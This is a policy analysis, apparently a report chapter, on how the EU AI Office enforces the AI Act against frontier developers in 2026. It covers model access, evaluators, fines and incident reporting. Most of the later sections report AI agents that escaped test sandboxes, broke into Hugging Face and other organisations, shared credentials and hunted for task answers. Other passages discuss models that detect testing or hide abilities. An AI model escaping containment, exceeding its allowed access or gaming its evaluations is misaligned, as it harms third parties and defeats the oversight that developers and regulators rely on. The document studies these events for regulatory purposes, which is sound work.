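The same maximum fine applies to every kind of breach, from a misleading answer to a failure to reduce a serious risk. The Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and it must consider commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The maximum fine is therefore very unlikely for one late reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

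### Testing a model from the inside

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for tests and fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission gained its powers.

When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. It can ask for the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The access can include everything the provider's employees have, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that.

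This access goes well beyond what many external evaluators get, and it could help with models that recognise when they are being tested. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model has to guess whether it is behaving well because it has noticed the test. Internal access is needed to suppress the signals associated with that recognition, which might show whether the behaviour changes without them. Researchers can't yet do this reliably.

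The Commission can also set minimum speeds and capacity for the access. Without these minimums, a provider could say it had given access while allowing only five runs at once. At that rate, it would take 50 days to complete the roughly 3,000 two-hour runs needed to reliably detect a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs.

The provider may have to switch off logging of the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Like the Code's rule on evaluators' inputs, this protects the test questions, and it also stops the provider from working out which risk the officials are worried about. But companies also use logs to detect theft, and the regulation contains no rule for reconciling the two aims. One solution would be for the Commission to keep its own record of the session and give the provider a copy after the case ends.

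The regulation limits access to what is appropriate for the evaluation's objectives, and providers will probably dispute what counts as appropriate. A company might accept that officials need its weights to study whether a model hides its abilities, but object to sharing them if officials only want to check how often the model refuses dangerous requests. The Code largely lets the developer decide what access is appropriate for its evaluators, but under the regulation the Commission decides first, and a company that disagrees has to persuade a court.

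### Who may test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

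The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract with a developer doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The shortage of evaluators probably makes that flexibility necessary, but it leaves a lot to the Commission's judgement. The company under evaluation can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This high standard of proof would make it hard for a company to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

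Experts must also protect what they see. Before appointing them, the Commission has to assess whether their security procedures are adequate, though the regulation sets no minimum standard comparable to the Code's for developers. An expert who copied a leading model's weights to a university server would create a new risk of theft. The safest way to test the most sensitive models is on the provider's own machines.

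### Interim measures and the route to a fine

The regulation's strongest provision on frontier risk is a paragraph on interim measures. The Commission can order urgent measures against a provider before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can also prevent a model from reaching the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

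An interim order could take effect within days, while a full case takes months, but the order's legal basis may be weak. The Commission adopted the regulation mainly under two provisions of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A company facing an interim order could argue that these provisions let the Commission set procedures, not create a power to ban a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency. The first company forced to delay a launch by such an order would have good reason to challenge it in court.

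A fine takes longer because the Commission first opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file if they promise not to pass it on. This protects rival companies, whose safety documents might be in the file.

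The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if the provider breaks a binding commitment or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground could be the most useful for models that a provider keeps modifying.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. A request for information, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten, not counting time the case spends in court. If a provider skipped a required evaluation on 1 October 2026, it could face a fine until October 2031, or until October 2036 if the Commission kept restarting the period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

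### The people who do the work

The unit that would run evaluations had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure of 40 AI safety staff, out of 140 in the whole Office. Even with all 38 of the Office's planned recruits, there would be fewer than 80 safety staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* summarises a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

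If one evaluation took five people eight weeks, 36 staff could run seven at a time, but only if they stopped reading Model Reports, answering companies and preparing legal cases. The real number is therefore much lower.

The Office can draw on outside help. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support its model testing and evaluation. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and the Commission says one part of the contract concerns the safety and security of AI agents. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model. Contractors can add skills faster than the civil service can recruit people who have them, but officials still have to choose the questions, judge the results and defend them in court.

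The Scientific Panel is the other main source of expertise. According to the European Commission, its 60 members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. Most work in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair, and the members include Bengio and Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the Code. Abate is also a member, so he advises the Office while belonging to a body that is supposed to alert it independently, although he is only one of 60.

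The panel can send the Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission then decides whether to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if it needs it for its work. This helps because outside experts who suspect a problem often lack the documents to prove it.

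On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. Members were still defining their initial work on evaluations and on risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which is slow for a body appointed on 1 June, though the panel had reacted quickly to the incidents. Neither of the Commission's accounts mentions a qualified alert.

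The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no legal powers over developers, but by its own account it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, several times as many as the EU's evaluation unit has in total. Companies give it access voluntarily, which allowed it to test Astra before release with the cyber classifiers switched off and to publish what it found. The AI Office could demand the same access from an unwilling company, but it has yet to publish a comparable evaluation of a frontier model. It must also read every provider's reports, while the institute can choose which models to study.

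Both bodies are much smaller than the laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, and their staff know the models far better than any official could. An inspectorate can work without matching them, but it needs enough specialists to recognise a bad test in a field such as virology, where a few resignations could leave the Office with nobody able to do this.

### The first requests, August 2026

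The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent companies requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the topics, based on an interview with Virkkunen. On safety, the Commission asked how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. On copyright, it asked companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered its informal questions, how they comply with EU rules.

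The safety questions were well chosen because they concern practices that a company carries from one model to the next. Outsiders can learn very little about some of these practices, such as physical security, by testing a released model. The question about evaluators was particularly timely because SecureBio got only four business days with Astra before its release on 3 September.

The AI Office probably sent its first requests for information on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late for the first requests. Euractiv reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week, and on the same day Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman who confirmed them. Mätzler's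 date, a Monday, fits both reports, and he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he is likely to have seen a request himself.

The total of more than 30 recipients is well supported, but the division between the safety and copyright questions is uncertain. According to Borak, the spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests across all topics. Euractiv and the Mondaq analysis instead give more than 30 for the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen later gave TVN24 figures of about ten for safety and about twenty for copyright. These add up to roughly the spokesman's total, which suggests that Euractiv gave the total as the number for one set. But Mätzler describes the safety questions as additional ones for systemic-risk providers, which suggests that some companies received both sets and that the two figures can't simply be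 added.

Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. She had told Euractiv that the Commission did not write to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. A company that received no request may therefore have been more open with the Commission than one that did, and a request is not evidence of a breach.

There is also some confusion about whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, companies may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer. According to the Mondaq analysis, the AI Act now has a similar kind of request for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but requests to model providers fall under Article 91. Under Article 91(5), reproduced in *Article 91 power to request documentation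 and information*, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen also said that requests would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe.

The title therefore doesn't make the answer optional. According to Euractiv, if a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with the first request, so the second looks more like a courtesy, or a way to strengthen the case, than a legal requirement.

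The companies' answers are not public. If Mätzler's date is right, the Commission had sent its requests 48 days before Arab 48 reported that it was reviewing the answers. The next formal step the Commission made public was to send OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their loss-of-control incidents, with input from the Scientific Panel. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes that inquiry as the first real test of the rules. The Commission's notices up to late November mention no formal evaluation, restriction or fine.

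### Too slow, or strong enough to go unused?

Some of the Commission's political allies think it is falling behind. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, said in an interview summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast changes. The newsletter also covers a New York Times investigation, which found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

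Suppose the Commission gives a provider four weeks to answer a request, then spends six weeks studying the reply, eight on an evaluation and four writing preliminary findings. The provider gets the minimum three weeks to respond, and the Commission takes another four to decide. The case would take 29 weeks, or almost seven months, which would be quick for a major EU investigation. By then the provider may have replaced the model, and any harm the model was going to cause has probably already happened.

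However, the Commission can still fine a company after it replaces a model, because the fine is for the company's conduct and the Commission has at least five years to impose it. If the fault lies in how the company tests or safeguards its models, the successor probably shares it, so a decision seven months later is still useful. The delay is most harmful when the danger comes from one particular release.

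Interim measures are supposed to deal with such releases, but the AI Office may not have the evidence in time. Until it receives the Model Report, possibly on the day of release, the Office has only the provider's notification and Framework, and whatever it has learned in conversation. To stop a launch, it would have to recognise a likely breach from these, or demand more information early enough to get an answer before the release.

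Astra shows how difficult this is even with a public warning. OpenAI announced on 7 August that the model might have reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, and released it 27 days later. The Commission already had its powers, and from 10 August it had the rule on interim measures, but it took no public step to delay the launch. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quoted Virkkunen as saying that a company should not put a system it calls very dangerous on the market.

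This doesn't prove that the Commission failed, because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, officials may have questioned the company privately, and a dangerous ability does not in itself breach the Act. But if the Commission thought the remaining risk was acceptable, it has not explained why, and if it hadn't reached a view by 3 September, the critics are right about its speed.

Defenders of the system can argue that a regulator with strong powers rarely needs to use them. The Commission's preference for dialogue fits this view, since a company has more reason to cooperate in talks if it knows the Commission can use those powers later. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as writing that the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply. In October she told Reuters that the Act was sufficient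 to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

For a large company, losing the European market could cost more than a fine. Suppose a provider earns 20 per cent of its revenue from selling the model in the EU. A three-month ban would cost it 5 per cent of its annual revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 3 per cent, and some customers would never return. The ban would cost more than the maximum fine for any provider that earns over 12 per cent of its revenue this way.

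The threat of a ban deters a provider only if it believes the Commission would carry it out. European businesses increasingly depend on these models, so a ban would hurt many of the people the Commission answers to, and the American government would probably treat it as a trade dispute. The New York Times found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more strongly, partly because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of acting alone. A provider could reasonably conclude that the Commission would remove its model only after something terrible had happened. The provider might take the threat of a restriction on one dangerous function more seriously, because the Commission could impose that without cutting off every customer.

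The August requests offer some evidence that formal powers change behaviour. The Commission sent the copyright questions to a group that included companies that had ignored its informal questions in the year before it could fine them. If Arab 48 is right that more than 30 companies have replied, most of the companies that had ignored the informal questions must have answered once they faced a possible fine. But answering a letter is much easier than delaying a model or rebuilding its safeguards, and the replies may be poor.

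Deterrence probably works best against open refusal, which the Commission can see immediately and punish without technical expertise. It works much less well against a provider that answers every letter on time but runs weak tests, because the Commission has to find the weakness before it can threaten a penalty. Hiring more evaluators would therefore do more for safety than raising the maximum fine. The Commission could also use its testing power at least once, on a leading model, so that providers know it may check their results.

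## The 2026 laboratory incidents and the duty to report them

The Commission asked its August questions about security after AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computers that summer without being told to. The incidents were the first serious trial of the Act's reporting duty, and they exposed a disagreement about whether the duty covers laboratory tests.

### What happened

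In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which use tools and take many steps on their own, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and searched for the answers to their tasks. Some identified Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, as a likely source.

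Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Its agents repeated one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset.

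Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and published a first account on 21 July.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to get past the barriers around them. According to the news agency Anadolu, the Claude models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the faulty tests went back to April.

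On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything.

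### What a company has to report, and how fast

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

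The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly causes actual harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Breaking into a computer isn't on that list, so an intrusion counts only if it leads to one of these harms.

The Commission takes a wider view. Its guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights by a person or by the model itself. It gives signatories a separate reporting deadline for each kind of harm. The last column of the table below applies these deadlines to a company that learned of its model's involvement on 20 July 2026, as OpenAI did.

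| Harm | First report due within | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| Death | 10 days | 30 July |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 4 August |

A signatory must report an incident once it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, even without proof. While the incident is unresolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports should explain the chain of events and its root cause, and mention any related near misses the company has detected.

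Meta, which didn't sign the Code, has only the Act's "without undue delay" to go by.

### Which harm, which model, which clock

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and there is no sign that it harmed anyone's health. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it would be hard to show that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure, and harder still to show that the disruption was irreversible.

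The argument based on fundamental rights is slightly better, because data protection is one of them and the agents obtained credentials and some private data, though OpenAI described the private data as limited. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that under the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, an infringement is reportable only if it interferes significantly with protected rights on a large scale. If the Commission read the definition the same way for models, this intrusion would probably not be reportable on this ground.

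The remaining category is harm to property. The agents took over servers that belonged to someone else and copied private code, and Hugging Face had to contain the damage. No court has decided whether copied data and a few days of emergency work amount to "serious harm to property" under the Act. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) was therefore right to raise the possibility that OpenAI did more than the Act required.

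The question is much easier to answer under the Code. When agents seize another company's production servers, that is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading. OpenAI might argue that the Code covers only attacks on a developer's own models and equipment, but the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the five-day deadline would apply either way.

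The duty to report depends on the model involved as well as the kind of harm. Taken alone, the internal research model probably falls outside Article 55, however dangerous it was, because the Act doesn't count unreleased research models as general-purpose models. In its first disclosure, however, OpenAI (2026) contrasted Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already on sale. If Sol was available in Europe, OpenAI was its provider and had to report serious incidents involving it.

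OpenAI could still argue that the research model caused the serious harm and that Sol's contribution was minor. Their contributions are hard to separate because the agents shared credentials and techniques on an improvised message board. In January 2026, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) had criticised the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. The Hugging Face attack didn't fit that pattern. OpenAI ran all the agents and could reconstruct what they did. If the agents had belonged to two companies, each company might have blamed the other's model and filed no report.

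The five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents' activity was probably connected to the break-in. A first report was therefore due by 25 July. Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them about the incident before it went public on 21 July, so the AI Office knew about it before the deadline. Euractiv confirms that OpenAI also reported the hack under the Act but doesn't give the date, so it is uncertain whether that report met the deadline.

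### Does the Act reach a test?

All of this assumes that the Act applies to events during a test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives a full account of his argument. Scannell thinks the law's drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it is a stretch to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service.

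An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Treating an agent's escape from a laboratory like a release makes sense as policy. Legislators exempted laboratory work because they expected it to stay in the laboratory, and a hospital whose records are stolen suffers the same harm whether the agent was a product or a prototype. But this reading has little support in the Act's text. The Act's duties begin when a company supplies a model for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent that breaks out has not been supplied to anyone. Effects on the EU market are part of the definition of systemic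 risk, but they don't make an unreleased model count as released.

The Commission can make little use of the exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended purpose. OpenAI did not intend to run such a trial, and it tried to keep its agents off the internet.

Researchers can lose the exemption in other ways. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their code and models alongside their papers may come under the Act, despite its promise not to interfere with science. This shows that the exemption has limits, but because the warning concerns deliberate publication, it doesn't establish that an accident would also end the exemption.

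The Commission has a safer argument that doesn't depend on the virus comparison. The exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market, so it can't cover a July test of a model that was already on sale. Besides reporting, OpenAI must also keep Sol and its physical infrastructure secure, and assess risks that stem from development. If the research systems that the agents took over also held Sol's weights, the security duty would apply regardless of the legal status of the model that led the attack.

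This argument would probably work for Anthropic too, at least for Opus 4.7, which belongs to a line of models the company sells. It fails when every model involved is unreleased. In that case, the Commission would have to rely on the official's broader reading, and Scannell's objection is strong.

### Reportable by luck

The law scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the article for the point that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the attack, although the incident was reportable according to the article's subtitle.

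A slightly different case tests their claim. If OpenAI had tested only the internal research model that July, the attack on Hugging Face might have been almost the same, since that model drove it. But no model on the market would have been involved, so the clearest ground for a duty to report would have been missing, and the duty would have depended on the Commission's contested reading of the exemption.

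The duty to report may not cover an attack on a victim with no business in Europe. In a similar case in Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The breach didn't affect the EU market, so if the agent ran on an unreleased model, even the Commission's broad reading wouldn't require a report to the AI Office, although the same model could attack a European ministry the following week.

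Third, if Hugging Face had blocked the agents at its first line of defence, there would have been no breach and nothing to report, even though the agents would have shown the same ability and willingness to attack.

Bastians and Herbosch are therefore right that the duty to report depends on circumstances that have little to do with how dangerous the models are. One of these circumstances works against safety, because under the narrow reading the duty is weakest for models that are still being tested before release. These are usually a developer's most capable models, and they are often tested with safeguards switched off. The gap is even wider for models that a company permanently keeps for its own use.

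The strongest objection to their pessimism is that other duties fill part of the gap. A developer releasing a model must assess risks that arose during development, and the Model Report should cover them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which an internal model from the same family as Astra found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. If that model was an early version of Astra, Astra's Model Report to the AI Office should have covered the episode. But that report was not due until 3 September, the day of release, and a model that is never released has no Model Report.

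The Commission could close some of the gap through guidance, for example by stating that a serious breach by any of a provider's models is relevant to the security of those it has released. Companies could ignore this, as they can the existing guidance. A reliable solution would require amending the Act so that its definition of serious incident lists cyberattacks and its reporting duty covers escapes from pre-release tests.

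### How the Commission responded

The first official response came informally on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, when Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed them before going public. One official said the companies would send more information and the Commission would then see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express.

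The requests for information followed in August. Borak reported that they came after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In early September the Commission also warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

On 18 September, a week after the researchers published their findings, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI also hadn't reported a separate case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

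Euractiv's headline presents the missing RubyGems report as a failure to follow EU rules, which goes further than the evidence. Nobody has shown that the agents caused any of the harms in the Act's definition. Even the researchers described an attempt to exploit a flaw, which is a near miss under that definition. The agents may also have been running on unreleased models. Euractiv says the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and it infers, more cautiously than its headline, that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. That inference is reasonable, since the Hugging Face incident, the only one known to have been reported, was also the worst.

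On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster incident reporting and described further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions. The framework was a useful change, but it left the company to decide what to disclose.

On 9 October Virkkunen publicly named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the Commission's requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which carries her interview with the German news agency dpa, notes that the Commission had earlier confirmed sending requests without naming any company. Five days later Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient and had sent both companies requests about the July incidents.

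These may not have been new letters. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes Virkkunen's speech in Dublin on 14 October, in which she listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in the August requests. In her remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, she said the security questions were about whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The likeliest explanation is that the October reports gave names and a purpose for letters the Commission had sent in August, though it may have sent further questions in between.

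The November questions were certainly a further step. Uuk summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, according to which the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information on four points:

- how many incidents had occurred;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest.

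The question about changed practices is about the corrective measures that a report should contain under Article 55, and the question about monitoring concerns future incidents that a company might fail to notice. The October and November accounts mention no finding that either company broke the law.

The reporting duty already applied in July, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until 2 August, so OpenAI could also object to a fine for anything it did before that date. That objection would be weaker for the RubyGems attack. The attack took place in May, but if the Act did require a report, OpenAI still hadn't filed one in September, when the Commission could enforce the duty.

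### How early was the warning?

The AI Office learned of the Hugging Face attack at least a week after it ended. That is fairly quick by the standards of computer security, and OpenAI could hardly have reported its agents' involvement before discovering it. The earlier warnings inside the company were more useful.

OpenAI's technical report describes several occasions when staff noticed the agents' activity. Around 26 May, one team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service that distributes software packages. OpenAI shut down the compromised installation, fixed the weaknesses it had found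 and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 11 July, the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

The break-in came 46 days after OpenAI's first sighting and 14 days after the June alarm. The Act didn't require OpenAI to report any of it, because none of the listed harms had occurred. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board at the time.

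The Code might have led to one earlier report. If OpenAI had classed the compromise it found on 5 July as a serious cybersecurity breach, it would have had to tell the AI Office by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the damage was still confined to OpenAI's own research systems, so the company could reasonably have judged that the breach was not serious. Even a report on 10 July would probably have changed nothing. At best, an official might have asked why the tests had resumed. The AI Office had no power to order a halt, and its evaluation unit of 36 people would have had one day to understand a technical problem that OpenAI's own staff had misjudged.

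An incident report is more useful for preventing the next incident, particularly at other companies. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that reports show where evaluations and documentation fell short, so that regulators and developers can adjust them. OpenAI found, for example, that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. When agents couldn't solve a task by honest means, they kept looking for another way. The AI Office could ask every provider whether it gives agents impossible tasks, and whether those agents have an acceptable way to give up.

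Some evidence suggests that the Commission used what it learned in this way. About five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, it asked the leading developers whether their test environments can contain the models they run. The question went to companies that had reported no incident, so one company's failure led to a check on its competitors. The Commission might have asked about security anyway, but probably not about models breaking out of test environments.

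The record on keeping the regulator informed is worse. In November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission still had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred. A working reporting system would have given it at least an approximate count. The panel's experts had already told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. Google's handling of a Gemini incident supports their concern. Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

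Companies have some reason to report more than they must. Reporting an incident is not an admission of fault, and a company that briefs the Commission privately can give its own explanation before the press covers the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission privately in July. But Hugging Face had published its own account before OpenAI's briefing, and an attack on a well-known platform was unlikely to stay unexplained for long. The RubyGems incident better shows what happens when an incident is less visible, and the AI Office received no formal report of it.

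Employees could also alert the AI Office. According to Help Net Security, the office's whistleblower tool lets people who work for or with a provider report anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Someone on the OpenAI team that saw the forbidden internet access in May could have used such a channel weeks before the attack. But a whistleblower has to recognise that something is wrong, and the staff who looked into the June alarm decided the test could continue.

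## Models used inside a laboratory or released to a few

In 2026 two developers held back models that they considered too risky for general release. From April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and kept the model for further training. Most of the Act's duties on models begin when a company places a model on the EU market. A company that holds a model back may therefore owe the AI Office less information about it, even if it does so because the model is dangerous.

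### Who in Europe could test Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of mainly American companies so they could fix flaws in their software before others found them, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The group, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the only model ever to have finished the attack. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

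The British institute published those results in April, when European authorities were still asking for access. The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked with Anthropic but could not test the model directly. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but a question about whether it had access to Mythos went unanswered. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had tried for weeks to gain access without success. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing a cyber model of its own with the AI Office.

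Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

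The invitation did not lead to access, at least at first. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, to the public. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that three days later the US government, citing a claimed jailbreak, ordered the company to take both models offline worldwide. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that, after an American export ban, the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". Almost three months after the British tests, there was no public sign that any EU body had run its own.

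IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Regnier had said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. But those powers would help only if the Act covered the model. The Commission can also demand access only to evaluate a model, while ENISA wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in European systems, and Chapter V gives ENISA no right to do that.

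### Was Mythos Preview on the EU market?

The Act makes no exception for a release to a few customers, so supplying a model to a single European company, even free of charge, could count as placing it on the market.

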